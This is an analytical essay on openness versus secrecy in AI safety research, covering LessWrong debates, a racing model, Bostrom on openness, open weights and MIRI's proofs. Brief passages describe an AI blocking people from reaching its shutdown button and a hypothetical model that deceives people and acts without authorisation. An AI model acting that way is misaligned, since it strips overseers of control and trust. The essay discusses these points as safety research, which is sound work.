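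Vladimir Nesov, another regular on the site, defended open research even though he thought Friendly AI would probably fail either way. He estimated a 95 per cent chance that people would never solve it if they worked on it now, and about 97 per cent if they waited until scientists could copy human brains onto computers. By his estimates, open work might make a disaster more likely in the next few decades and still improve the odds in the end. Dai had more hope for later routes that relied on copied brains or more intelligent humans, and feared that open research would lead to an unfriendly AI before anyone could try them. Neither had much evidence, and a difference of two percentage points between guesses is far too small to base a policy on.

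Nesov proposed starting the research openly and continuing it in secret later. He argued that a secret project would probably never get started without a body of theory and some gifted young mathematicians, and that open research could supply both. Publishing would become more dangerous as the theory approached a working design, but he thought it was too early to stop because the existing theory was "nil". Dai replied that researchers would have to stop publishing well before the secret project began, because other people would continue the research for some time after they stopped.

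Secrecy can also stop teams from warning each other. In 2011 a LessWrong post, *Self-improving AGI*, proposed a "semi-covert international effort", modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, which would pretend that its AI was only about as intelligent as a person. Its author mainly feared that the public would try to stop the project. One reader answered that secret teams couldn't tell each other which lines of research led to dangerous machines. Three teams might each make a discovery that, used alone, produced an AI that only seemed nice, when combining all three might have produced a better one. The reader also said that if the public caught the project lying, nobody would believe it again.

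Publishing warnings can make the outcome safer, but some warnings are dangerous to publish. If researchers warn others that a certain design would produce a powerful and unfriendly AI, they also tell careless researchers that the design might work.

Another reader asked the institute to be more open about its strategy, fearing that if the institute ever became rich, it would start building a Friendly AI without properly considering the risk of leaking its advances or setting off an arms race. The institute could have explained its reasoning about these risks without sharing a design.

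### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the fear of an arms race into a short mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI works properly, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

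A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows how able the other is. Call the gap in ability *g*, the enmity *e* and the leader's safety *s*. The runner-up can draw level with the leader by cutting its own safety to *s* − *g*. If it wins that way, it has a chance of *s* − *g* of getting a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, there is a chance *s* of a success worth 1 − *e* to it. It has no reason to overtake as long as

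*s* − *g* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *g*/*e*.

In Armstrong and colleagues' result, the leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety of *g*/*e*, capped at 1.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The runner-up could match the leader by cutting its own safety to 0.2, for an expected value of 0.2. It would also get 0.2 by letting the leader win, because an enmity of 0.5 halves the value of the leader's 0.4. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety just under 0.4, and would prefer that to the 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win.

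| Gap in ability | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |

If the leader publishes its research, the runner-up can catch up. Narrowing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 per cent. But Armstrong and colleagues also suggest sharing discoveries as one way to build trust. If publication also lowered enmity to 0.2, the chance of disaster would fall to 50 per cent, below the original 60. The two effects cancel out when enmity falls to 0.25. Without estimates of both effects, the model can't show whether publication makes a race safer, and nobody knew how to measure either.

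People often remember the paper for a different result, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and abilities between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows even its own ability, because cutting safety adds too little to a team's chance of winning. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own ability, and 42 per cent if each also knows the other's. With five teams that know their own and each other's abilities, it is 67 per cent. When enmity is low, however, the risk may be higher if teams know only their own abilities than if they also know each other's.

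This is an argument against announcing how close one is to success, which is different from publishing research. A lab can do either without the other. For example, it can publish a safety method without revealing its progress. Armstrong and colleagues added that secrecy about abilities might make it harder for teams to build the trust they would need to reach an agreement.

The model also assumes that each extra unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. A published safety method might reduce that slowdown. If it halved the slowdown, the runner-up would gain only half as much speed by skipping precautions, and the leader could be twice as safe. With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues didn't make this calculation, but they suggested steering research towards designs for which taking risks brings little advantage.

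A critic on LessWrong complained that people who choose what goes into a model can get whatever answer they want. The critic objected that this model left out reputation, although car makers fit airbags partly because accidents are bad for business. Another reader answered that an organisation can also protect its reputation by hiding its accidents, as the Soviet Union tried to do after Chernobyl. Concern for reputation also does little to prevent a disaster that would leave no customers.

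There is little historical evidence of how much risk leaders would accept. Shulman (2011) describes how Manhattan Project physicists wondered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their informal calculations suggested this was extremely improbable, and a more formal study confirmed it, but only after the tests. Military and political leaders never had to choose between the bomb and safety, so nobody found out what they would have done.

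### Bostrom on different kinds of openness

The fullest treatment of the question came just after this period, in Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He separately considered openness about code, scientific results, safety methods, abilities and goals, and distinguished near-term from long-term effects.

In the near term he favoured almost every kind of openness. Code and ideas cost next to nothing to copy, so publishing them lets more people use what already exists. He was less sure about the years after that. A law that made every company publish might discourage investment, since companies would find it harder to profit from their ideas. A single lab that chose to publish would probably speed up progress. He pointed out that labs had a selfish reason to publish, because the best young researchers wanted to show off their work and preferred employers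 who let them.

For the distant future, he considered two problems: how to make an AI do what its designers intend (the control problem) and how to get its owners to use it for the common good (the political problem).

He thought openness might bring superintelligence sooner. Almost 1 per cent of the people alive die each year, so even a small acceleration could save many lives if superintelligence turned out well, but it would also leave less time to prepare. Safety research was likely to be fairly open anyway, so a general move towards openness would help other AI research more than safety research. But he didn't expect openness to change the date much, and gave this effect little weight.

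He was much more worried about a close race. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computers and data, and more of them will be near the front. Suppose a team has a working AI but needs another six months to make it safe. With a long lead, it can take the six months. In a close race, it would lose to someone less careful if it waited, and among many competitors there would probably be at least one willing to go ahead without safeguards. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

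Openness makes it less likely that one group will keep all the benefits of AI. Bostrom agreed that this could matter, but he didn't think openness would necessarily spread power evenly. If everyone has the algorithms, those with the most computing power have an advantage, and they are mostly people and governments that are already rich. If the last step is instead a single clever idea, openness helps small groups, because any group might add that idea to what everybody already knows. Without openness, each group has to discover everything for itself, which favours large ones. A small secret team of the kind Yudkowsky wanted would therefore have done best in a world where everyone else published.

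Bostrom also doubted Hibbard's hope that good AIs would restrain bad ones. Developers who share code may build AIs with the same flaw. And many competing AIs might still do nothing for people. He observed that competition among modern humans did not help the other human species who lived alongside them.

Openness can also affect whether a government takes over an AI lab. If the lab discloses what its AI can do, officials can see when to step in. But publishing its code leaves less for them to seize, because everyone already has it. On this reasoning, a government has most to gain by taking over a lab that publicizes its results but keeps its methods secret.

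Bostrom generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and about how it makes decisions, because it builds trust and gives rivals less reason to cut corners. He thought openness about abilities had mixed effects. Openness about safety methods seemed to him "unambiguously good", provided it didn't give away too much else. Outsiders could then help with safety, and he thought developers were more likely to deceive themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities. Dai had doubted that researchers could share safety methods without giving away too much else, at least for the mathematics the institute was doing.

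For code and scientific results, the answer depended on timing. If superintelligence was still far off, anything published now would have spread by the time it mattered, so a project might begin in the open and close later. Nesov had proposed a similar plan in 2012. Bostrom noticed that both plans weakened one of the main reasons for openness, which is to assure everyone else that they will share in the benefits. A project that can stop being open whenever it likes gives them no such assurance. Goertzel made the same point about OpenAI, writing on his website that it was starting with open-source development but had not committed itself to openness for the long term.

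Bostrom called his analysis tentative. His case against publishing code assumes a race to build one decisive machine, in which the leader needs time to make the machine safe. Someone who agrees with Hanson that progress will be gradual and widely shared has less reason to fear a close race and can give more weight to the benefits of publishing.

### Open weights in 2026

Much of the current argument is about whether developers should release model weights. On 24 July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter in favour of this. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI, and interpreted the letter as an attempt to discourage the US government from restricting open-weight models.

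Several of the letter's reasons would have been familiar to Hibbard and Goertzel. Microsoft (2026) and the other companies argue that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates a few points where everything can go wrong. They add that defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers already use advanced AI. Many of the companies would make money from open models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them. That is a good reason to look for evidence elsewhere, though it doesn't make the letter wrong.

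CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the dangers of proprietary systems are considerably greater than "any imagined catastrophe" from the misuse of open ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that regulators should permit powerful open models by default. They should restrict a model only if there is good enough evidence that it poses an unacceptable risk, and they can't reduce that risk in a less burdensome way. This is sensible when people can deal with a danger after discovering it. It works less well for model weights, which a developer can't recall once others have copied them, and for superintelligence, where the evidence might arrive too late.

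Goertzel and Pitt asked in 2012 whether there was some middle way between a secret installation and a project like Linux. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes one, with several levels of access, wider release for models that developers have shown to be safe, and more public spending on monitoring and responding to misuse. The proposal depends on tests that can show a model is safe before its release.

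*Beyond the Binary* also notes that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in a few months. Bostrom's imaginary team needed six months to make its AI safe, which is at least as long. If a leading lab had to stop to work on safety, open developers might catch up before it finished, and other closed labs would probably catch up even sooner.

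## Who would find the errors of a closed team?

A team that hides its design loses the outside readers who Hibbard hoped would find its mistakes. If the one-chance argument is right, the team can't find them by switching the machine on either. The Singularity Institute hoped to avoid both problems by proving mathematically that the design was safe. With such a proof, it would matter less how few people had seen the design.

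### What the team hoped to prove

Legg had said in 2006 that no one could do this, and Yudkowsky had answered that he wanted to prove only that the AI's intentions would stay friendly.

People who doubted such proofs often cited the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. But programmers can still prove that particular programs will stop, such as one that only counts down from ten. Similarly, a team that wants to prove something about its AI can look for a design that makes the proof possible.

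Yudkowsky explained his narrower aim in October 2013, when Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford, met him and Muehlhauser to question MIRI's plans. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he said the theorems would be about the AI's reasoning, not its surroundings. The AI would have to use probabilities to guess about the world, and he wanted near certainty only where it rewrote itself.

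He wanted it there because small risks add up. Suppose each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the AI's goals, regardless of earlier rewrites. The goals then have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites (0.999^1000), and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000. Wilson, who had doubted the value of large teams in 2005, made this argument on a mailing list about AGI. He thought a theory of safety would soon become useless if its uncertainty grew with every rewrite, and he would settle for probabilities only if a full proof was impossibly difficult. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky hoped for an AI built with enough insight that it would never make a change that put its values at risk.

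The less a proof covers, the more people have to check in some other way. They would still need to choose good goals and make sure that the program they were running was the one in the proof. Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* doubted that developers would reach that point. It predicted that someone toying with advanced machine-learning code would unexpectedly end up with a superintelligence, and it saw no way to prove such a system friendly "everywhere and always".

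### Proofs that turned out to be wrong

A team can also choose the right thing to prove but make a mistake in the proof. Dai knew this from cryptography. To prove that a system is secure, cryptographers define what an attacker can do and what counts as breaking the system. They then show that anyone who could break it could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is very hard. The proof may contain an error, or the definition may leave out something real attackers can do. Dai had both dangers in mind when he made the comparison that Karnofsky later quoted.

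In 2002, for example, Dai published an attack on SSH, a widely used system for logging in to distant computers. Three cryptographers then designed repaired versions and proved them secure. In 2009 another group found a way to recover small pieces of the encrypted text, and it worked against one of the repaired versions too. The proof didn't cover this attack because its model of SSH treated decrypting a message as a single step. Real programs decrypted the message's length first and then waited for that much data, so an attacker could learn something from how much data they accepted before reporting an error.

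Proofs that an ordinary algorithm is correct seem to fail less often than cryptographic proofs, and one reader asked Dai why he expected Friendliness to resemble cryptography instead. The reply, apparently from Dai, was that programmers can test an algorithm and discard a bad one before anybody tries to prove it correct, and that "correct" is easier to define than "secure". Friendliness looked even harder to test and define than security.

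Software can now check a long proof line by line, so a team working in 2026 has much less to fear from errors in the proof. But its definition of "friendly" could still leave out something people care about, and a proof checker wouldn't detect that because it only confirms that the design meets the definition.

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* used Yudkowsky's own idea of "logical uncertainty" against the institute. He had written a lot about this idea, which holds that a reasoner should treat even mathematical claims as more or less probable because it might have made a mistake. He wanted it mainly so that an AI could reason about itself, but the post pointed out that it applies equally to the institute's proofs. The post added that any AGI people could build would have to differ greatly from the mathematically perfect version, so a proof about the perfect version might not apply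 to the real one.

Strangers try to break whatever cryptographers publish, and they earn a reputation if they succeed. A closed team would lack this advantage. But public code doesn't ensure that anyone finds a flaw in time. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012) observed that even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, which are open source and were written for security, had contained flaws that let attackers in. People did find these flaws, though, and users could install a repaired version the next day.

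### A team that can stop

Dai had made his comparison in an argument with Shulman. Dai had asked how talented a team would need to be before its attempt to build a Friendly AI did more good than harm. Shulman doubted that talent mattered most, since it makes both good and bad results more likely. He cared more about how the members weighed evidence, what motivated them and the culture they worked in, and he mentioned background checks. He also wanted them to find out whether a theory of Friendliness was possible before they wrote any code.

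Shulman highly valued a small team's ability to stop, which Yudkowsky called "halt, melt, and catch fire". He expected a team that could stop to be much less likely to build an unfriendly AI and much more likely to build nothing. He accepted that a small team wouldn't have this ability automatically and that the institute would have to work for it.

It is reasonable to want a team that can give up a design. Five people who agree with one another can do it in an afternoon, while a company with investors and a thousand employees may find it hard. But the five will stop only if they see that something is wrong, and people chosen because they think alike may all miss the same error. Dai worried about false proofs that the team would believe. A team with such a proof would think it had met its own high standard.

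Another LessWrong regular was more confident. He thought a team of people like him would be very unlikely to build an unfriendly AI, because he believed he could tell when he understood something and when he didn't. But most people who have published a false proof probably also believed they understood it.

Dai also wanted outsiders to be able to check the institute's strategy, including any decision to start building, and suggested publishing the minutes of its board meetings. Muehlhauser opposed this. He said that most of the arguments took place outside the meetings, and that the institute would have to spend a lot of time explaining decisions that looked arbitrary. He expected to learn more from an hour each with Bostrom and Paul Christiano, a young researcher associated with the institute, than from four hours writing something for passers-by to comment on.

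Dai replied that LessWrong readers had already made significant progress on decision theory, and that some had become the institute's research associates. Anna Salamon then admitted that when she had given reasons like Muehlhauser's, they had been rationalisations, and that she had really wanted to avoid alienating people and starting conflicts. Her admission suggests that a group can easily persuade itself that its reasons for keeping quiet are better than they are.

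### The record of philosophy

Shulman's defence had been that a good team would adopt very high standards of proof. Dai returned to it in a 2013 LessWrong post, *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, and argued that no team could meet those standards, because a Friendly AI depends on philosophy as well as mathematics. Its designers have to make assumptions about questions such as what is valuable and what counts as a person, and the AI may then apply those assumptions forever. Philosophers have made progress on many such questions but have fully settled almost none. Dai asked why a team would aim for a standard it could foresee missing.

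Dai was taking what forecasters call the outside view, predicting how a project will go from how similar projects have gone. People who take the inside view predict from the project's own details. Yudkowsky himself had written that the outside view does better when the problems are alike, people tend to be too optimistic and unforeseen troubles are common. Dai thought this described philosophy well.

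One reader objected that philosophy's record looks worse than it is, because people stop calling a problem philosophical once somebody solves it. Dai answered that the problems that had left philosophy were mostly ones where people could check an answer by experiment or mathematical proof. He didn't think people could check answers to the questions behind a Friendly AI in those ways.

Yudkowsky expected that once people were no longer confused, each true answer would fit on a page or less. Dai replied that the answer to whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science, is a single yes or no, but the problem is still hard. He added that nobody knows how to prove a philosophical answer the way a mathematician might settle that question. The best people can do is keep looking for flaws in an idea and slowly gain confidence as they fail to find any.

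Yudkowsky also did not think he could learn much about his own chances from the failures of other philosophers, since they thought and worked in ways he would never consider. He made an exception for Gary Drescher, who had independently reached Yudkowsky's solution to the problem of free will. Yudkowsky said he would have been nervous if Drescher had then spent decades failing at another of the problems Yudkowsky meant to solve.

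This is a poor defence. If nobody else's record applies to Yudkowsky, their failures don't count against him, but he also has no evidence that people like him succeed. Dai asked about the people who originated utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of ideal prediction. They were very able, but all of them missed problems in their ideas that came to light later. Even Drescher had doubts about an approach to decisions that Yudkowsky and Dai both favoured, when Dai last discussed it with him.

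Dai said he was afraid that Yudkowsky would solve the problems "incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly", not that he would fail and waste his donors' money. His example was metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, which Yudkowsky used to say he had solved. Dai could read the solution only because Yudkowsky had published it. He found it unsatisfactory and wrote several posts explaining why.

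Christiano disagreed with both of them. He saw no reason to think that people had to solve these problems before building a human-level AI, and he asked Dai for one example of a problem they would have to solve first. He said people could instead try to build machines that do what people would have wanted if they had thought for longer, or machines that leave their owners in control and able to make further choices. He argued that there are usually many ways to reach a goal, so it would be surprising if all of them required the same impossible step.

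Dai couldn't give a single example, because he thought each design would raise its own hard problems. Christiano's design, for instance, needed an exact account of what it means to have "thought longer". Dai also doubted that careful people could stay in control for long. Each time AI improved, they would have to stop to work out new safety methods, while people with simpler values or shorter time horizons went ahead.

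Christiano's approach would make the errors of a closed team much less serious. If people stay in control, they can discover and correct a philosophical mistake later, and outsiders have time to point it out. Dai's objection is mainly about competition. He gave good reasons to fear that those who wait would lose a race, but they don't show that one team should try to settle every question before it launches its AI.

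### One philosopher or a thousand physicists

A commenter, apparently Dai again, had raised a more practical problem in 2012. The plan in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* seemed to call for one philosopher of Yudkowsky's type and a group of mathematicians, and the commenter asked how the others would catch the philosopher's mistakes. The commenter argued that if the institute couldn't find a second person good enough, that alone was reason not to build the team. The commenter also wanted recruits who strongly suspected that every idea had a flaw, since they would look harder for flaws than people who merely had something to protect.

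The institute's author thanked the commenter and promised a follow-up that would take these points into account. The points deserved a response. A good mathematician can check whether a theorem follows from a definition of friendliness, but the team also needs somebody who can argue with the definition's author to notice that the definition is wrong.

Secrecy doesn't always prevent this kind of argument. Some LessWrong readers cited the Manhattan Project as a secret project that worked. Another reader answered that the project employed a sizeable share of all the physicists in the Western world, and that its scientific leaders wanted them to discuss their work with one another. A project that size needs outside reviewers much less. The reader thought the Manhattan Project was a misleading model for the institute, because nobody in AI was then planning anything nearly as big.

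The Manhattan Project also leaked. According to the same exchange, most of the Soviet Union's spies in those years acted from conviction rather than for money, and people on a secret AI project might develop qualms of their own. A closed team with a handful of members may keep its secret, but it has few people to find its errors. A team of thousands can review its own work but probably can't keep it secret. Even the Manhattan Project didn't rely on internal criticism alone, since its physicists could test a bomb in the desert before anyone used one.

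### Karnofsky examines the institute

When Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, interviewed the institute's staff in 2011, he said that he knew too little about AI to judge their research. He therefore looked for signs that other people could recognise, such as patents, publications, products or the support of experts. He thought that if the staff had rare insight, they should be able to turn it into something impressive, and that trying to do so would keep them accountable to something besides their own intuitions.

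The staff gave Karnofsky two reasons for having so little to show him. They said they had often changed direction, and that Yudkowsky's programming language, Flare, might have become impressive if he hadn't decided it was the wrong problem. They were also wary of patents and products, because knowledge that helped people build AGI could work against their mission. Karnofsky suggested that they prove themselves on something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation. They disagreed but said they might change their minds.

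If the institute was right about the danger, it had a good reason to hold back its best work. But secrecy left outsiders unable to tell a team with important results from one with none.

The institute had some supporters. The investor Peter Thiel had given it $250,000 the previous year, out of a total of $500,000 to $700,000. Tallinn had spent several days around San Francisco looking for someone with a good rebuttal to its ideas and had found no one. According to GiveWell's record of Tallinn's answers, Moshe Looks, the lead AGI developer at Google, had told a conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

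Karnofsky was still not satisfied in 2012. He hadn't seen Thiel or the inventor Ray Kurzweil, another supporter, endorse the institute's specific views, and their talks made him think they disagreed with those views. Tallinn's search was better evidence that few people had thought about the argument than that the argument was sound.

Karnofsky's more serious complaint about the institute's attitude to criticism was that its staff and supporters often wrote as if they were more rational than other people. He knew of no good evidence for this. He had read and enjoyed most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, but someone can write sensible essays about what makes a good basketball player without being able to play. He would have been more impressed by a successful business, a major prize or a clear innovation.

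He expected this belief to do practical harm. People who think their critics are less rational have little reason to improve their arguments when critics reject them. They may also hire people who already agree with them, and trust their untested theories too much. This would be bad for any charity, but worse for a closed team, because it relies on its own members to notice when it is wrong.

Karnofsky also raised the 2009 theft of $118,803 from the institute, about 22 per cent of its $541,080 budget for that year. He thought that a loss this large in such a small organisation pointed to a major failure in hiring or financial controls, and he had seen no satisfactory public account of it from the institute. The theft is some evidence about how well the institute noticed and dealt with ordinary mistakes, though it is no evidence against anyone's mathematics.

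Muehlhauser read the criticism before Karnofsky published it and largely accepted it. He said the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He had already begun to make changes. *Building toward a Friendly AI team* listed several from the previous nine months, including a strategic plan, a donor database and an office where the staff worked together. The institute was also hiring a professional bookkeeper and moving its rationality training into a separate organisation.

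### Workshops and published problems

By 2013 the institute, now called MIRI, was asking outsiders for help with its mathematics. It invited mathematicians and computer scientists to workshops and began publishing problems for them to work on. At the workshop in November 2012, Christiano and others developed a new way for a mathematical system to reason about the truth of its own statements. He later gave a talk on it at Harvard and began writing it up for a journal.

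MIRI's best-known problem was the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose that an AI acts only after proving that its action is safe. Before building a successor that works the same way, it must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a mathematical system can prove "if I can prove *P*, then *P* is true" only when it can already prove *P*. The AI therefore can't trust in general the proofs of a successor that uses the same system. It would have to check every proof itself, which would defeat the purpose of building something more intelligent.

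The 2013 conversation shows how hard it was for outsiders to review this work. Yudkowsky thought the Löbian obstacle might not be an obstacle to AI at all, and valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt had heard him say several times that it wasn't a big obstacle, and had taken him to mean that it was a small one. Yudkowsky was baffled that his view was so hard to get across, since he had stated it in the paper, which Steinhardt had only skimmed.

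They did better with another problem. Yudkowsky wanted a design for an AI that pursues a goal and rewrites itself, yet has no reason to stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt suggested that it pursue its goal as well as it can while following a rule to shut down whenever it receives the signal. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would block anyone it saw reaching for the button, so that the signal never came. Steinhardt agreed. Yudkowsky had found the flaw in a minute or two, and he wanted other researchers to find the flaws in their own ideas the same way.

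He complained that people who invented theories of Friendly AI never seemed to ask how they could fail, whereas people who work in computer security invent a system and then immediately try to break it. He gave Karnofsky's "Google Maps AGI" as an example. Karnofsky replied that he had looked for problems with the idea, asked other people what was wrong with it and published it because their answers made no sense to him. He thought people criticised their own theories of Friendly AI so little because they didn't take the subject seriously. He also pointed out that a field can be good at criticism even when its members aren't. Steinhardt offered himself as an example, saying that his adviser was always yelling at him for not criticising his own ideas enough.

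Yudkowsky's history supports Karnofsky on this point. He recalled going through about ten theories early on and finding a fatal problem in each, before *Creating Friendly AI*, which he now thought was "also crap". He was a tough critic of his own work, but he could be slow. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* places one realisation about his 1997 AI proposals in late 2002. A closed team that took five years to notice a mistake might launch its AI before noticing it.

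Karnofsky concluded that the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained, and that it needed a large, varied community of first-rate academics, like the one that works on string theory. Yudkowsky said he would be more enthusiastic if he could imagine everybody learning to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning to build an ordinary AGI five years earlier. He expected only about a tenth of the work to concern the AI's goals. The rest would go into building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard, and Muehlhauser said that other people could use such knowledge to build an AGI. If most of that knowledge had to stay private, outsiders could check the AI's goals but not most of the AI itself.

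They also disagreed about how to recruit reviewers. Steinhardt and Amodei thought that academics needed only a clear description in ordinary English and could work out the mathematics themselves. Yudkowsky thought that MIRI would have to solve at least half of a problem before anyone else could take it on. Steinhardt drafted a summary of the whole discussion, but Yudkowsky felt it misrepresented him on several points and wrote his own versions. MIRI (2014) published Steinhardt's and Yudkowsky's statements side by side, leaving out a couple of points that the participants couldn't agree how to phrase.

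### Karnofsky's second thoughts

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016), Karnofsky announced that he had come to take the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. He gave his reasons in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

In 2012 Karnofsky had assumed that a subject as important as AI risk would have experts, and that they were ignoring MIRI because they had strong arguments against it. Then he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning, whose colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking silly, and didn't seem to have particular reasons for rejecting it. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but it got a good deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed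 that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky decided that no existing field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about these risks than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

This addresses his complaint about endorsements, but it makes the review problem worse. If MIRI's staff were among the few people who had thought hard about the subject, hardly anybody outside MIRI was ready to check their work.

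Karnofsky also partly changed his mind about feedback loops, which involve repeatedly trying something and correcting it. He had read more history and found people who achieved a lot mainly by reasoning. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, for example, argued from simple principles for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women. Karnofsky now saw some hope for projects that couldn't be tested along the way. He still thought that much of the community around MIRI undervalued feedback, and that it was unwise to bet on an idea merely because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws.

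Bentham is only a partial precedent for a closed team, because his readers could argue with him and later generations could drop whatever he got wrong.

Karnofsky thought that MIRI had become better run and had dealt with some of his criticisms. But he had once expected programmers to be able to check an AI by seeing how it reached its conclusions, and deep learning, in which a program learns from data by adjusting huge numbers of weights, made that look extremely hard. This is as much a problem for insiders as for outsiders, since the people who train such a system can't simply read what it has learned.

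MIRI eventually got some of the review he had wanted. *MIRI update and fundraising case* mentions that Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers and several outside reviewers commented on MIRI's recent papers, and that MIRI replied. MIRI could receive this ordinary scientific criticism because it had published the papers.

### If a laboratory stopped itself

Shulman's hope might also apply to a company far larger than the team he had in mind. In a hypothetical case, a company shelves a new model just before release because its own staff found in testing that the model deceives people and does things nobody authorised.

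Such a case would show that a developer can halt without an outsider forcing it to, even if it isn't a small team and has commercial reasons to go ahead. But the company would give up fairly little by stopping if it could release a better model a few months later. Shulman wanted a team that would abandon a whole line of research, perhaps after years of work and with nothing to replace it.

The imaginary testers also caught a kind of fault they were looking for, in a model they could safely run and observe, whereas Dai feared the faults that a team doesn't know to look for.

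Estimating how many faults a company misses takes more than one success. Someone else has to examine the same model independently. Suppose a company's testers find 20 faults and outside testers find 10, 5 of which are already on the company's list. The company has then caught half of what the outsiders found. If it has also caught about half of all the model's faults, there are about 40, of which the two groups together have found 25. The estimate will be too low if both groups tend to notice the same obvious faults, but nobody could make one without the outsiders' list. The outside audits that AI companies have begun to accept could supply such a list if the auditors examine the model before its release and without first seeing the company's findings.

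## Why should anyone trust the people in the team?

Outsiders who can't examine a team's work have to decide whether to trust the people doing it. Critics of the Singularity Institute said that the builders were vain, that power would corrupt them, and that even sincere people would misjudge their own competence. The critics often ran these objections together, but any one of them can be true of a person without the others. A vain engineer may still do careful work, for example, and being modest and honest doesn't prevent someone from making a mistake that kills everyone.

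### Vanity, corruption and misjudgement

Vanity was the easiest charge to support. Yudkowsky had joked in 2000 that he was the obvious person to decide how to program the AI, and his manner had annoyed people ever since. But an annoying manner isn't dangerous in itself. A critic would have to show that pride affected the work, such as by showing that the team kept a bad plan because dropping it would have been embarrassing.

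Corruption was much harder to show, because the institute had no power to abuse. Hibbard argued from history against trusting a small elite. To apply his argument to particular people, a critic would need to know how they had behaved when they could gain by breaking a promise and nobody could stop them. Good behaviour at a small charity is weak evidence of how someone would behave in that position.

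Sincerity is also weak evidence that someone can be trusted. One LessWrong reader cited the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who thought that hypocrites are more convincing if they don't admit the hypocrisy even to themselves. Intelligence doesn't guarantee concern for others either. A reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* pointed out that oil executives are evidently capable, yet seem more willing than most people to risk others' lives. The same reader added that an institution can push a decent person into serving its values instead of his own.

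People with good motives can still misjudge things. To prove that they had, a critic would want to know how often they had been sure of something and wrong, how long they took to notice, and whether somebody else noticed first. Karnofsky had found no good evidence that the institute's staff were as rational as they believed, and some of the best evidence that they might not be came from Yudkowsky himself.

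### Yudkowsky on his own mistake

At sixteen, Yudkowsky believed that a sufficiently powerful self-improving AI would turn out well without any special effort to make it friendly. He didn't admit there was a problem until he was twenty, and even then he kept going at full speed. It was late 2002 before he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that it would have killed everyone, to the extent that the design was coherent enough to do anything.

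He told this story on Overcoming Bias in September 2008. He had always worn a seat belt, he wrote, because he knew he could die. But he had grown up loving technology and had never really believed that the future could go wrong. He had assumed that if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity, the Singularity would take care of itself. He had even written careful, clever arguments for accepting the risk of going ahead without full knowledge, and acting on them would have been fatal.

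He tried to avoid two ways of sparing his pride. Saying that he had almost destroyed the world would have exaggerated his importance, but saying that he had never had any working code would have let him off too easily, because he had fully intended to build the AI and run it.

Yudkowsky thought other AGI researchers were making the same mistake. They could vividly imagine a rival beating them, but not their own error leading to "the thud of six billion bodies". Stopping was also hard, because a researcher who admitted he wasn't ready to write code immediately lost the status that set him apart from everyone else who didn't know how to build an AGI. Yudkowsky decided that he "was not being graded on a curve". Even the best project in the world would not save anyone if it wasn't good enough, so he resolved not to proceed until he knew it was safe.

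The essay counts against the charge of vanity, at least in its simplest form, because he changed his plans and then published an embarrassing account of why. But it strongly supports the charge of misjudgement. A clever and sincere person spent years pursuing a plan that, by his own account, would have ended in disaster. He caught the error himself, without the help of any safeguard, after he came to understand the subject better, and he was lucky that nobody had given him the money and means to finish sooner.

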